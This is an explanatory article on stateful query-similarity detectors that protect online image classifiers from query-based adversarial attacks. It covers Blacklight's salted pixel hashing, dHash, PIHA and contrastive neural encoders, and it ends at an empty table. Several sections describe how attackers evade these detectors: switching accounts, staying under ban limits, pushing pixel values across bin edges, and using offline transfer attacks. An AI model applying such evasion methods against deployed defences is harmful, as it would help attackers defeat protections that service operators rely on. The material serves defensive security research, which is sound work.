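# Detecting attacks on image classifiers by hashing queries: pixel-level hashes, neural-feature hashes and the similarity threshold

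## What is a query-similarity detector meant to catch?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Companies rent out classifiers over the internet. A customer opens an account, sends an image and receives a label, while the network stays on the company's servers. Each image sent is called a query. A query-similarity detector is a security measure for these services. It stores a compact code for every image it receives and flags any new image that is too similar to an earlier one, because someone searching for a picture that the classifier gets wrong usually sends a long run of nearly identical images.

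Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced query-similarity detection for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They called it stateful because the system keeps a history of queries. Earlier defences mostly judged each image on its own, and researchers had found serious flaws in most of them.

### The attacker's problem

To a classifier f, an image x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs on which much of this research runs, have 3,072 of them. If y is the correct label of x, then Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, define an adversarial example x′ by two conditions:

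f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The classifier must get the altered image wrong, and the alteration must be no larger than ε, the perturbation budget. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since anyone can get a different answer by sending a different picture. The letter p specifies how size is measured. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the original and altered images over all the values together. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.05 lets every value move by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must return a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

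An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the classifier's error and the rate at which the error would rise. They can then alter the image accordingly. A customer of an online service has no copy of the network, so they have to send an image, look at the answer, alter the image and send it again. This is called a query-based attack.

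NIST (2025), the US standards agency, divides these attacks by what the service returns. In a score-based attack, the service returns the classifier's confidence in its labels, so the attacker can tell when a change has moved "dog" from 90% to 89%. In a decision-based or label-only attack, it returns only the winning label, and most small changes have no visible effect. Scores greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), three score-based methods needed a median of 50 to 116 queries per success against a CIFAR-10 classifier. With labels alone, the best attack tested on CIFAR-10 in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in 14% of runs within 500 queries and in 81% within 5,000. These results are not quite comparable, because Krone's attacker could aim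 for any wrong label while Yuan's had to reach a chosen one, but *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) also puts the general difference at dozens of queries against thousands.

Researchers disagree about whether label-only or score-based attacks matter more. Chen and colleagues regard label-only access as the most realistic setting. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) concentrates on score-based attacks, arguing that they are stronger and harder to stop. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* that a service can make its scores less useful by truncating them or adding noise.

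The rest of the threat model, which sets out what each side can do, is fairly settled. *Blacklight*, by Li, Shan and colleagues, describes a pixel-level detector of the same name. It assumes that the attacker cannot look inside the network but can submit millions of queries and controls many accounts and internet addresses. The defender sees every query and every answer, but has finite storage and so must clear the history, perhaps every day or two.

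### Why the queries look alike

Most query-based attacks need a substitute for the gradient they cannot calculate. One widely used method, NES (short for natural evolution strategies), makes n copies of the current image x, adds a little random noise σδᵢ to each, and measures the loss L, a number that expresses how wrong the classifier is, on every copy. The estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/nσ) · Σ L(x + σδᵢ) · δᵢ

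The sum gives more weight to noise patterns that raised the loss, so it points roughly in the direction in which the loss rises. A gradient at x describes the classifier only near x. The estimate gets worse if the copies are far away, because the classifier's outputs then reflect a different region, so the copies have to stay close to x and therefore to one another.

NES needs many more queries when the classifier returns only a label. It then has no score for a noisy copy of the image, so it sends a cluster of further copies around that one and uses the fraction that receive the wanted label in place of the score. With the default settings that Chen and colleagues give, four noisy copies and fifty queries around each, a single step of the attack takes 200 queries. A given pixel value typically differs by less than one brightness step out of 255 between any two of those images. The whole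 attack took 325,200 queries on average.

Boundary-following attacks work differently but also produce many similar queries. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it towards the original. It alternates small steps straight towards the original with small random steps sideways, and keeps a step only if the label stays wrong, so each image differs only slightly from the one before. Newer attacks combine both ideas. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common cycle: estimate a gradient, take a step along it, then locate the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) by repeatedly halving the interval between two images. Similar queries accumulate during the estimation and the halving.

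Attacks that search at random, without estimating a gradient, also send similar queries. Many start at the original image and keep every query within the budget ε of it, so any two queries differ by at most 2ε.

The queries must be close together, but how close is less certain. When Chen and colleagues increased NES's sampling radius from 0.001 to 0.064, the average distance between an image and its fifty sampled neighbours rose from 0.032 to 2.32, and the attack still worked reasonably often. An attacker who knows about the detector can therefore spread the queries out somewhat, but the estimates become less accurate and the attack needs more queries.

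The gap is wide for attacks that make no such effort. Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight attacks against a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs. They compared the L2 distance between consecutive attack queries with the distance between benign images in 2,000 random pairs. On average, the attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together. This is strong evidence that an attack differs from ordinary mixed traffic. However, random pairs are an easy comparison, because some benign images, such as successive frames of a video, are far more alike than two random photographs.

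### The detector in five steps

Hooda and colleagues break query-similarity detectors down into the same few parts, and the systems differ mainly in how they encode an image. A query passes through five steps.

1. **Encode.** The system turns the image into a compact code. Blacklight uses a pixel-level hash, which fixed rules compute from the pixel values; Chen and colleagues use a neural-feature hash, a short vector from a network trained to give similar pictures similar codes.
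2. **Store.** The code goes into the query store, the database of codes from past queries.
3. **Compare.** The system looks for the earlier codes nearest to the new one, either by counting the hash values they share or by measuring the distance between vectors.
4. **Apply the threshold.** If the match is closer than the similarity threshold allows, the system flags the query.
5. **Respond.** The service rejects the query, bans the account or does something else.

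The choices made in the second and fifth steps have little to do with images but greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues keep a separate store for each account and ban an account when the detector flags it. They measure success by the number of accounts an attacker uses up. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections; NES set off 6,377. Both attacks set off about one detection per 51 queries. This is nearly as often as the rule permits, because the rule averages the distance to the fifty nearest earlier queries and the history starts afresh after each detection.

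Whether 288 accounts is a deterrent depends on what an account costs. Chen and colleagues assume a real expense, such as a valid credit card or telephone number. Li, Shan and colleagues assume that fake accounts are cheap, in which case the per-account design fails badly. In one of their traces, the attacker moved to a new account after every ban, and the service answered 322 of 328 queries. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the success rate was the same with the detector as without it. A more careful attacker could estimate how many queries lead to a ban, stay below that number on each account, and never trigger a detection.

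A shared store, which compares each query with everyone's earlier queries, removes the benefit of switching accounts, but searching it can be slow. When Li, Shan and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into a single history for the Chen detector, checking each new query took 12 seconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classification itself. Blacklight is designed largely to make that lookup fast. Sharing also means that one customer's query can match a stranger's, for instance when both upload the same popular picture.

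Banning a flagged account seriously harms an innocent customer flagged by mistake, but does little to an attacker with spare accounts. Rejecting only the flagged query denies an innocent customer just one answer, but it stops an attack only if the detector flags most of the attack's queries, since every answered query reveals some information about the classifier. The attacker also learns from a rejection which image was too close to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying a ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker cannot tell which query triggered it. Li, Shan and colleagues considered returning misleading answers but decided against it because inventing consistent false answers takes more computation and record-keeping.

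### Three measures that can disagree

The false positive rate is the share of benign queries that the detector flags. The attack detection rate is the share of attacks in which the detector flags at least one query before the attack succeeds. Detection coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 benign queries in a day, along with three attacks, A, B and C, of 1,000 queries each. The detector flags 10 of the benign queries, 980 queries in A, one early query in B, and none in C.

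| | Flagged | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign queries | 10 | 10,000 | false positive rate 0.1% |
| Attacks with at least one flag | 2 | 3 | attack detection rate 67% |
| Queries in attack A | 980 | 1,000 | coverage 98% |
| Queries in attack B | 1 | 1,000 | coverage 0.1% |
| Queries in attack C | 0 | 1,000 | coverage 0% |

Attacks A and B count equally towards the detection rate. If the service only rejects flagged queries, A still gets 20 answers and B gets 999, so B will very probably succeed. If the service bans flagged accounts and accounts are expensive, the single flag in B may be enough to stop it. The right way to measure a detector therefore depends on how the service responds to a flag.

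Published detectors have caught attacks while flagging only some of their queries. With account switching, the Chen detector caught each of the eight attacks after 52 to 54 queries, but its coverage, the share of attack queries it flagged, was only 1.0% to 2.1%. Blacklight detected every run of the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 with a coverage of 64.4%. About a third of the queries got through, but no run succeeded within 100,000 queries when the service rejected the flagged ones. Li, Shan and colleagues explain that this attack approaches the original image slowly and that Blacklight catches it at a later stage. Coverage is an average over the whole attack, so it does not show whether the unflagged queries were early, exploratory ones or late ones that would have completed the attack.

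### Which way is up

Blacklight keeps up to 50 hash values for each image and flags a query that shares more than 25 of them with an earlier one. Raising that threshold to 40 would make it flag fewer queries. The Chen detector flags a query when its average distance to earlier ones falls below the threshold, so raising that threshold makes it flag more. Hooda and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their general description requires a similarity above the threshold, while their theorem requires a distance that does not exceed it. The effect of raising a threshold therefore depends on whether it applies to an overlap or a distance. The terms "looser" and "tighter" are safer. A looser threshold treats a weaker resemblance as too similar and so flags more queries of every kind, while a tighter one flags fewer.

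### Attacks that leave no trail

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another that does the same task. An attacker can therefore train or download a surrogate model, use its gradients to prepare the image offline, and send the finished image to the real service as a single query. The store then holds nothing similar to that image, unless someone has already sent the original picture. Chen and colleagues call these zero-query attacks and state that, by definition, their approach cannot detect them.

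How much this matters depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 images to fool a common network, ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, then tested them on other networks. Images made with a standard method fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 57.9% of the time, and a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, 14.5% of the time. One of the stronger methods reached 84.6% and 46.3% on the same two networks. These rates may be too low for an attacker who needs one particular image to work, but not for one who can try many different images.

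Some surrogate attacks do query the target, to label training data for the surrogate. Hooda and colleagues note that one such technique builds each new training image by slightly perturbing an earlier one, which again produces similar queries. A detector can also catch hybrid attacks, which start from a transferred image and refine it by querying. Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against two of these attacks on CIFAR-10, and it detected every run and flagged about 99% of the queries.

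Chen's group and the Blacklight group both propose defending against purely offline attacks by pairing the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which hardens the classifier by training it on altered images. The Blacklight group tested this combination on CIFAR-10 against a single surrogate attack, published in 2017, which never succeeded, but Wang's comparison includes many later methods.

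Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used fairly simple methods, such as cropping, masking or blurring an image, rather than the optimisation-based attacks that a query-similarity detector is built to catch.

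## How does a pixel-level hash recognise a nearly identical image?

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short code of fixed length. Cryptographic hashes, which protect passwords and software downloads, seem poorly suited to comparing images, because changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output and leaves the new code with no usable relation to the old one. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) contrasts them with perceptual hashes, whose codes should stay the same when someone crops a picture or saves it in another format. A store of cryptographic hashes would catch a customer who sent the same file twice, but it would miss nearly everything in a query-based attack, because each query differs from the others by at least a little noise.

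Blacklight first rounds an image's pixel values so coarsely that most small changes disappear. It then cuts the image into thousands of overlapping pieces and applies a cryptographic hash to each one separately, so a change that survives the rounding alters only the hashes of the pieces that contain it. Two nearly identical images therefore share many hash values, and the number they share indicates how alike they are.

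### From pixels to a fingerprint

The first step rounds each pixel value x:

Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / q⌋

Here x is the pixel value, from 0 to 255, q is the quantisation step, which Blacklight sets to 50, and the brackets mean "round down". Without the salt, the formula would sort values into bins 50 brightness steps wide, so that 0 to 49 becomes 0 and 50 to 99 becomes 1. The salt is a secret random offset that the defender generates for each position in the image. "Mod 255" takes the remainder after division by 255, so sums that pass the top of the scale start again at the bottom. For example, a pixel value of 203 with a salt of 120 gives 323, which becomes 68 and falls into bin 1. The detector must use the same offsets for every query in the store, since otherwise two copies of one picture would fall into different bins. The classifier still receives the image as the customer sent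 it, because only the detector uses the rounded values.

Blacklight then flattens the image by joining its rows end to end. A CIFAR-10 picture becomes a single line of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A window of w values slides along this line, moving p values at a time, and produces

N = (|x| − w + p) / p

segments, where |x| is the number of values in the image. With the CIFAR-10 settings of w = 20 and p = 1, that makes 3,053 windows. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 values, and every value away from the ends of the line belongs to 20 windows.

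The system applies a cryptographic hash to each window separately. Li, Shan and colleagues use SHA-3 with a second secret salt, while Hooda and colleagues describe the system with the older SHA-256. The choice makes little difference here because the output of either is effectively a random number, identical for identical windows and unrelated for windows that differ anywhere.

A small example shows the effect. It uses eight pixel values, bins of 50, windows of three values and no salt.

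| | Original | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 61, 148, 203, 97, 33, 176, 220 | 13, 60, 151, 202, 96, 35, 175, 221 |
| Bins | 0, 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 1, 0, 3, 4 |
| Windows | 012, 124, 241, 410, 103, 034 | 013, 134, 341, 410, 103, 034 |

All eight pixel values have changed, but only the third has crossed the edge of a bin. This changes the hashes of the three windows that contain it. The other three windows have the same binned values in both rows, so their hashes match. A single hash of the whole row would not have matched the original row's hash.

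Storing all 3,053 hash values for every small picture would be wasteful, so Blacklight sorts them as numbers and keeps the 50 largest as the image's fingerprint. Because the hash scatters its outputs at random, these 50 come from windows all over the image, but the same windows always give the same 50 values. Two identical copies therefore share all 50, and two images that have 80% of their windows in common share about 40. If Blacklight instead picked 50 windows at random for each image, two identical copies would share fewer than one window on average. An attacker cannot tell which windows will supply the 50 values without knowing the secret salts.

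Li, Shan and colleagues took the method from programs that detect plagiarism, spam and malware by hashing overlapping runs of characters. There, a copied passage keeps its hash values wherever it appears in the new document, but the salted formula removes that property. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right pairs each value with a different offset, so even a window whose contents are unchanged will usually hash differently.

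### What the salt is for

An attacker who knows the algorithm can try to change every window's hash while altering as little of the image as possible. Changing one value in every 20 is enough, which is 153 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If a value is already near the edge of a bin, a slight change moves it into the next bin.

Li, Shan and colleagues built this attack to test their own system. The attacker first sends pairs of queries that differ very slightly and checks whether the service rejects the second. By repeatedly halving the range of possible answers, the attacker works out the window length and the quantisation step, then uses the step to locate the bin edges. The attacker then places the changes where they will alter the hashes of the most windows. Versions of this attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 in 15% to 25% of runs with the salt switched off, but in none with it on,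 because the salt gives every position its own hidden bin edges.

Even with the salt, someone who knows that q is 50 can always change a value's bin by moving the value 50 steps, since no bin is wider than that. Queries altered in this way got past Blacklight when the Blacklight group gave the attacker the settings. The attack still failed in every run, because the answers to such heavily altered images revealed too little about the classifier's behaviour near the original. Those runs used attack methods available at the time, and a later method might be able to use such coarse answers.

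### How much noise breaks a window?

A rough calculation shows how alike two images have to be. Suppose that noise moves a pixel value by δ brightness steps. If the value is equally likely to lie anywhere within its bin, a move smaller than the bin carries it over an edge with probability |δ|/q. A window keeps its hash only if all w of its values stay in their bins, so

P(window survives) ≈ (1 − E|δ|/q)^w

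where E|δ| is the average size of the move.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 2.55 brightness steps. It changes each value by about 0.8 of that on average, or 2.03 steps, so each value has a 2.03/50 = 4.1% chance of changing bin. A window of 20 values stays unchanged with probability 0.959²⁰, about 44%, and a window of 50 values with probability 0.959⁵⁰, between 12% and 13%. Since the fingerprint is in effect a random sample of the windows, about 22 of its 50 values should match with 20-value windows and about 6 with 50-value windows.

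The table gives estimates from the formula for a clean image and a noisy copy of it, with q = 50.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Matches out of 50, window of 20 | Matches out of 50, window of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46 | 41 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 9 | 1 |

Blacklight flags a query that has more than 25 matches. By this estimate, an average pair drops to 25 matches at noise of about 0.008 with the shorter window and 0.003 with the longer one. Most people cannot see differences that small, so Blacklight can fail to flag a pair of images that look identical.

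The queries in an attack such as NES are usually similar enough for the hash to match them. With the sampling radius of 0.001 that Chen and colleagues started from, each noisy copy should share about 46 hash values with the image at the centre of the cluster. Two noisy copies should share about 45 with each other, because each has its own noise. If the service accepts only ordinary image files, whose pixel values are whole numbers, rounding removes most noise this faint before the detector receives the image, and the expected number of shared hash values rises to about 49.

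The formula's assumptions hold fairly well for Blacklight. Pixel values in real photographs are not spread evenly within bins, and neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Without the salt, all the values in a window might therefore fall near the middle of their bins, where a small change would not move them to another bin, or near the edges, where it could. The salt's offsets are drawn evenly from the whole scale, which removes both problems.

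The salted formula slightly overestimates the number of matches. The scale of 255 does not divide evenly by 50, so after five full bins there is a sixth that is only 5 steps wide, and the extra edge makes crossings more frequent than the formula assumes. Counting six edges on a scale of 255 lowers the estimates at noise of 0.01 from 22 matches to 19 and from 6 to 4. These estimates are also averages, and with only fifty windows, the count for a particular pair of images will often be three or four higher or lower.

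Hooda and colleagues added Gaussian noise of various strengths to images and recorded how often the detector matched each noisy copy to its original. On ImageNet, where Blacklight uses the 50-value window, it matched fewer noisy copies once the noise passed 0.01.

The formula best describes noise spread independently over every pixel, and other changes behave quite differently. Brightening a whole picture by 10 steps out of 255 is barely noticeable, but it gives every value a 20% chance of changing bin. A window of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.8²⁰, about 1%, so fewer than one of the 50 hash values should match. Repainting a small patch changes far fewer hash values, even if the new colours are very different. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 8 by 8 pixels covers 24 consecutive values in each of eight rows, if the three colour values of each pixel sit side by side. It can touch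 at most 8 × (24 + 19) = 344 of the 3,053 windows, so about 44 of the 50 hash values should still match. Consistent with this estimate, Blacklight flagged more than 97.6% of the queries of Sparse-RS, an attack that alters a patch.

### Choosing the bins and windows

The same formula explains most of what the Blacklight group found when they varied the settings. Wider bins absorb more noise and so produce more matches. At noise of 0.01 and with windows of 20, the estimated number of matches is below one for bins of 10 steps, 22 for bins of 50 and 33 for bins of 100. In the group's tests, the share of attack queries that Blacklight flagged rose quickly as the bin width q went from 1 to 50, then levelled off for every attack except the Boundary Attack. Wider bins also discard more of the detail that distinguishes images, and the false positive rate rose to more than 0.1% as q approached 100.

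More values have to stay the same for a longer window to match, so Blacklight flags fewer attack queries, but unrelated images are also less likely to share a window by chance. Li, Shan and colleagues use windows of 20 by default and lengthen them to 50 for ImageNet, because its images are large, and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a black background. Pictures of two different digits are both black in the corners, so a window that lies wholly in the black at the same position has the same hash in both. A longer window is more likely to include part of the digit.

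Keeping fewer hash values (S) makes the sample less reliable, and false positives became noticeable when S was below about 20. The step between windows, p, made little difference, as expected from the formula. With a step of 10, a CIFAR-10 image has 306 windows instead of 3,053, but each window has the same probability of surviving noise as before, and 306 is enough to choose 50 from. A longer step therefore saves computation with almost no loss in detection.

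### Searching a million fingerprints

Comparing images pixel by pixel would be far too slow for a busy service. The Blacklight group found that comparing one 224-by-224-pixel image with a million stored ones this way took 23 minutes on a server with a six-core processor.

Fingerprints allow a much faster search because the system can look for exact matches between hash values. Blacklight keeps an index that lists, under each hash value, the images whose fingerprints contain it. It looks up a new query's 50 hash values and counts how often each image appears, which gives the number of hash values that image shares with the query. It skips the fingerprints that share no hash values with the query, which are nearly all of them. Li, Shan and colleagues described this in an earlier version of their paper as counting collisions in a hash table, with an average running time that does not depend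 on the number of stored queries.

The search is fast on average because unrelated images rarely share a hash value, so most entries in the index are short or missing. But if thousands of customers sent pictures with the same blank border, some entries would become long and those lookups would slow down. The group left a more efficient matching algorithm to later work.

The fingerprints take up little storage. Each hash value is 32 bytes, so a fingerprint of 50 values takes up 1,600 bytes, and a million fingerprints take up 1.6 GB. A raw CIFAR-10 picture is only 3,072 bytes, so its fingerprint is still about half its size. An ImageNet picture is 150,528 bytes, about 94 times the size of its fingerprint. The paper mentions that Facebook's moderation systems handled 300 million images a day. Fingerprints for one day of those images would take up about 480 GB, not counting the index.

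With a million stored queries, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on an ordinary desktop processor, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds on a graphics card. Computing the window hashes took 99% of Blacklight's time, and the lookup took almost none. Larger images take longer because they have more windows to hash. An ImageNet image has 150,479 windows of 50 values each, 49 times as many windows as a CIFAR-10 image, whose windows have 20 values each. Hashing on a graphics card was about 20 times faster, taking 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet. At that ratio, an ImageNet image would take roughly 400 milliseconds on the desktop processor, several times as long as a typical classification.

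### dHash: a code for the layout of a picture

Perceptual hashes discard fine detail and describe the rough layout of light and dark, rather than preserving the detail and counting how much of it survives. The simpler ones are pixel-level hashes, as Blacklight's is.

The programmer Neal Krawetz described a pixel-level hash called dHash (short for difference hash) in a 2013 blog post. dHash converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 9 pixels across and 8 down. In each row, it compares every pixel with the one to its right and writes a 1 if the brightness rises and a 0 if it does not. Each row of nine pixels gives eight comparisons, so the eight rows give 64 bits.

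To compare two such codes, a program counts the positions at which they differ. The normalised Hamming distance divides that count by the number of bits k:

d(x, y) = (1/k) · Σ |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)|

where hᵢ(x) is the i-th bit of the code for image x. If 3 of 64 bits differ, the distance is 0.047.

Brightening the whole picture changes none of the 64 bits as long as no pixel reaches the top of the scale, because adding the same amount to two neighbours does not change which is brighter. Noise also has little effect. Shrinking a 224-by-224 picture to 72 pixels by averaging combines about 700 original pixels into each new one, which reduces independent noise by a factor of about 26. A bit flips only if the two neighbours were almost equally bright to begin with. According to *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), earlier studies found perceptual hashes robust to small amounts of resizing,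 recolouring, watermarking, cropping and blurring.

These qualities are excellent for finding copies of a known photograph, but they cause false positives in a query-similarity detector. When Li, Shan and colleagues tried dHash for attack detection, it wrongly flagged more than 10% of benign images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and 67% of the frames in a collection of videos of people's faces. Blacklight's false-positive rates on the same kinds of image were 0.37% and 1.74%. A stricter limit on the number of differing bits would have lowered dHash's rates, but only by a limited amount, because two frames of a person speaking to a camera can have exactly the same layout of light and dark at a scale of 9 by 8. No threshold on the 64 bits can separate such frames from an attack.

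The matches are correct, since the frames are near-duplicates. They are false positives only because the detector treats similarity as a sign of attack, and dHash matches far more images than a noise-sensitive hash does. Blacklight has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of harmless images that Blacklight might flag.

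### PIHA: comparing patterns of colour

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) presents a perceptual hash designed specifically to detect query-based attacks. The hash keeps more detail than dHash and compares colours instead of brightness. Hooda and colleagues describe its steps.

PIHA first blurs the image slightly with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 3-by-3 square around it. It then converts the colours from red, green and blue to hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (vividness) and value (brightness), and keeps only the hue. Next it divides the image into blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and adds up the hues in each block. Independent noise in the 49 pixels partly cancels out in the sum, so relative to the total it is about seven times weaker than in a single pixel.

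The last step is a local binary pattern, a standard way of describing texture. It compares each block's sum with those of its eight neighbours and writes a 1 for each neighbour whose sum is at least as large and a 0 for each of the others, which gives the block an eight-bit code. As with dHash, the code records only which of two neighbouring sums is larger, so a small change in the sums has no effect unless it reverses a comparison.

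Using hue makes the code insensitive to overall brightness. For a pixel whose largest component is red, the hue is

hue = 60° × (G − B) / (R − min(G, B))

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue. Adding the same amount to all three leaves both differences unchanged. A pixel of (200, 120, 80) has a hue of 60° × 40/120 = 20°. After brightening by 10 steps it is (210, 130, 90), and the hue is still 20°. Multiplying all three by the same factor does not change the hue either, because the factor cancels. Exceptions arise when a component reaches the top of the scale. Brightening the same pixel by 80 steps would take red to 280, which the image format cuts to 255, and the hue then shifts to about 25°. The 10-step brightening that should leave Blacklight with less than one matching hash value has almost no effect on PIHA.

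Hue is much less dependable in grey areas, where the denominator of the formula is close to zero and a tiny change in a pixel can greatly alter the result. A pixel of (101, 100, 100) counts as red, with a hue of 0°, while (100, 101, 100) counts as green, with a hue of 120°, although the two look identical. In a purely grey image, all three components are equal and hue has no meaning, so software normally sets it to zero everywhere. Any two such images would then have the same PIHA code, however different they look. This probably explains why Li, Zhang and colleagues got poor results from PIHA on MNIST, whose digits have only one channel. They had copied that channel three times to make a colour image, and they used Blacklight's code for MNIST instead. X-rays and scanned documents should cause the same problem.

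### How PIHA performs

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives PIHA's original threshold as a distance of 0.05, so the detector flags a query if no more than about 5% of its code differs from that of an earlier query. Li, Zhang and colleagues express the same rule as a similarity of 0.95, where similarity is the share of hash values that are identical. They lowered the threshold to 0.8 for their own tests because PIHA performed best at that value.

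The original similarity threshold of 0.95 may be too strict for small images. If the blocks do not overlap, a CIFAR-10 image contains only 16 whole blocks, so a single differing block code would lower the similarity to 15/16, or about 0.94, and the detector would let the query through. A threshold of 0.8 allows three differing codes. An ImageNet image has 1,024 blocks, so a threshold of 0.95 allows about 50.

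The looser setting produced the following results when Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed attack queries with benign ones at a rate of 1 in 100. FPR is the false positive rate, and CelebaHQ is a set of celebrity face photographs. Square is a score-based attack that searches randomly by changing square areas of the image. HSJA adds gradient estimates to the Boundary Attack, and QEBA is a variant of HSJA that estimates the gradient in fewer directions. SurFree searches for promising directions near the decision boundary without estimating a gradient.

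| Attack | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 FPR | ImageNet coverage | ImageNet FPR | CelebaHQ coverage | CelebaHQ FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98% | 0.36% | 90% | 0.10% | 92% | 0.08% |
| Square | 96% | 0.19% | 98% | 0.04% | 99% | 0.05% |
| HSJA | 97% | 0.44% | 95% | 0.10% | 92% | 0.07% |
| QEBA | 97% | 0.46% | 95% | 0.09% | 85% | 0.07% |
| Boundary | 75% | 0.47% | 35% | 0.10% | 69% | 0.08% |
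| SurFree | 53% | 0.22% | 6% | 0.05% | 14% | 0.03% |

PIHA flags most of the queries from four attacks but far fewer from the Boundary Attack and SurFree. Li, Zhang and colleagues blame the threshold, which they consider much too high for those two. PIHA did better than Blacklight against both on CIFAR-10, but its false positive rate was several times Blacklight's for most attacks. PIHA's higher false positive rates on CIFAR-10 than on the larger images are consistent with the number of blocks, since two unrelated pictures are more likely to match when each has a handful of codes than when each has a thousand. No attack succeeded against PIHA in this test, even when it flagged a low share of the queries.

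Wang, Chen and colleagues obtained a worse result for PIHA with the original threshold. Averaged over seven attacks and five image datasets, 5% of attacks succeeded against PIHA, compared with 1% against Blacklight. Most of PIHA's failures came from Square, which succeeded in 28% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet. The stricter threshold probably accounts for part of the difference between the two studies, but the form of the attack may account for more. Li, Zhang and colleagues limited the L2 norm of Square's changes, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues limited the change to each value. Under a limit on each value, the usual form of Square raises some colour components and lowers others by the full amount allowed. This directly alters the hue, which PIHA relies on to withstand changes in brightness, so that protection does not work against Square.

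PIHA also mistakes benign video for attacks. When Li, Zhang and colleagues sent it the frames of 100 videos from YouTube Faces, it flagged 23.66% of the frames. dHash had a false positive rate of 67% on the same collection, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the two groups of researchers sampled the frames differently. Blacklight's false positive rate was 31.68% in Li, Zhang and colleagues' test, compared with 1.74% in the test by its designers, who first removed frames that matched others pixel for pixel.

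The evidence on speed is also mixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a shorter delay per query with PIHA than with Blacklight, and adopted PIHA's code for their own detector partly because they found it more efficient. Hooda and colleagues planned to compute each detector's false positive rate on a million images, but for PIHA on ImageNet they stopped at 100,000 and extrapolated because of the computation required.

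## How does a neural-feature hash recognise a similar image?

Pixel-level hashes follow hand-written rules, which fail to match some images that have barely changed. Brightening an image by ten steps, for instance, leaves Blacklight with almost no matching hash values. The designer of a neural-feature hash instead collects examples of changes that should not matter and trains a network to ignore them.

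The network, called an encoder, converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the image's position in a space. In the detector that Chen and colleagues built, a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values becomes an embedding of 256 numbers. The detector uses only the distances between embeddings, and the individual numbers have no simple meaning such as "brightness" or "fur". Training adjusts the encoder until two versions of the same picture lie close together and different pictures lie far apart.

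Comparing two images by the distance between their pixels would need no training, but Chen and colleagues saw two problems with it. A small rotation or shift changes so many pixel values that the distance becomes large. The service would also have to store a full copy of every customer's image, which takes up space and creates a privacy risk.

### Training on pairs of pictures

Chen and colleagues first trained a small three-layer network to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, with 76% accuracy. They then replaced its last layer, which produced the labels, with a new layer that outputs 256 numbers. The network could already pick out shapes and textures, but it had learned to treat all dogs alike, and a query-similarity detector has to tell one photograph of a dog from another.

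The second round of training teaches that distinction with two kinds of pairs. A positive pair is a training picture and an altered copy of it. The copy is altered in one of eight ways: shifting, rotating, cropping and enlarging, brightening or darkening, changing the contrast, multiplying all pixel values by the same factor, or adding one of two types of noise. A negative pair is any two different training pictures, even if both show dogs.

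For a positive pair with embeddings eᵢ and eₚ and a negative pair with embeddings eⱼ and eₙ, the training minimises the contrastive loss

L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

The first term is the squared distance between the two versions of one picture, so it falls as they move closer together. The second term penalises different pictures only when the distance between them is less than the margin, m. Chen and colleagues got the best embeddings with m = √10, or about 3.16.

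| Pair | Distance | Squared distance | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
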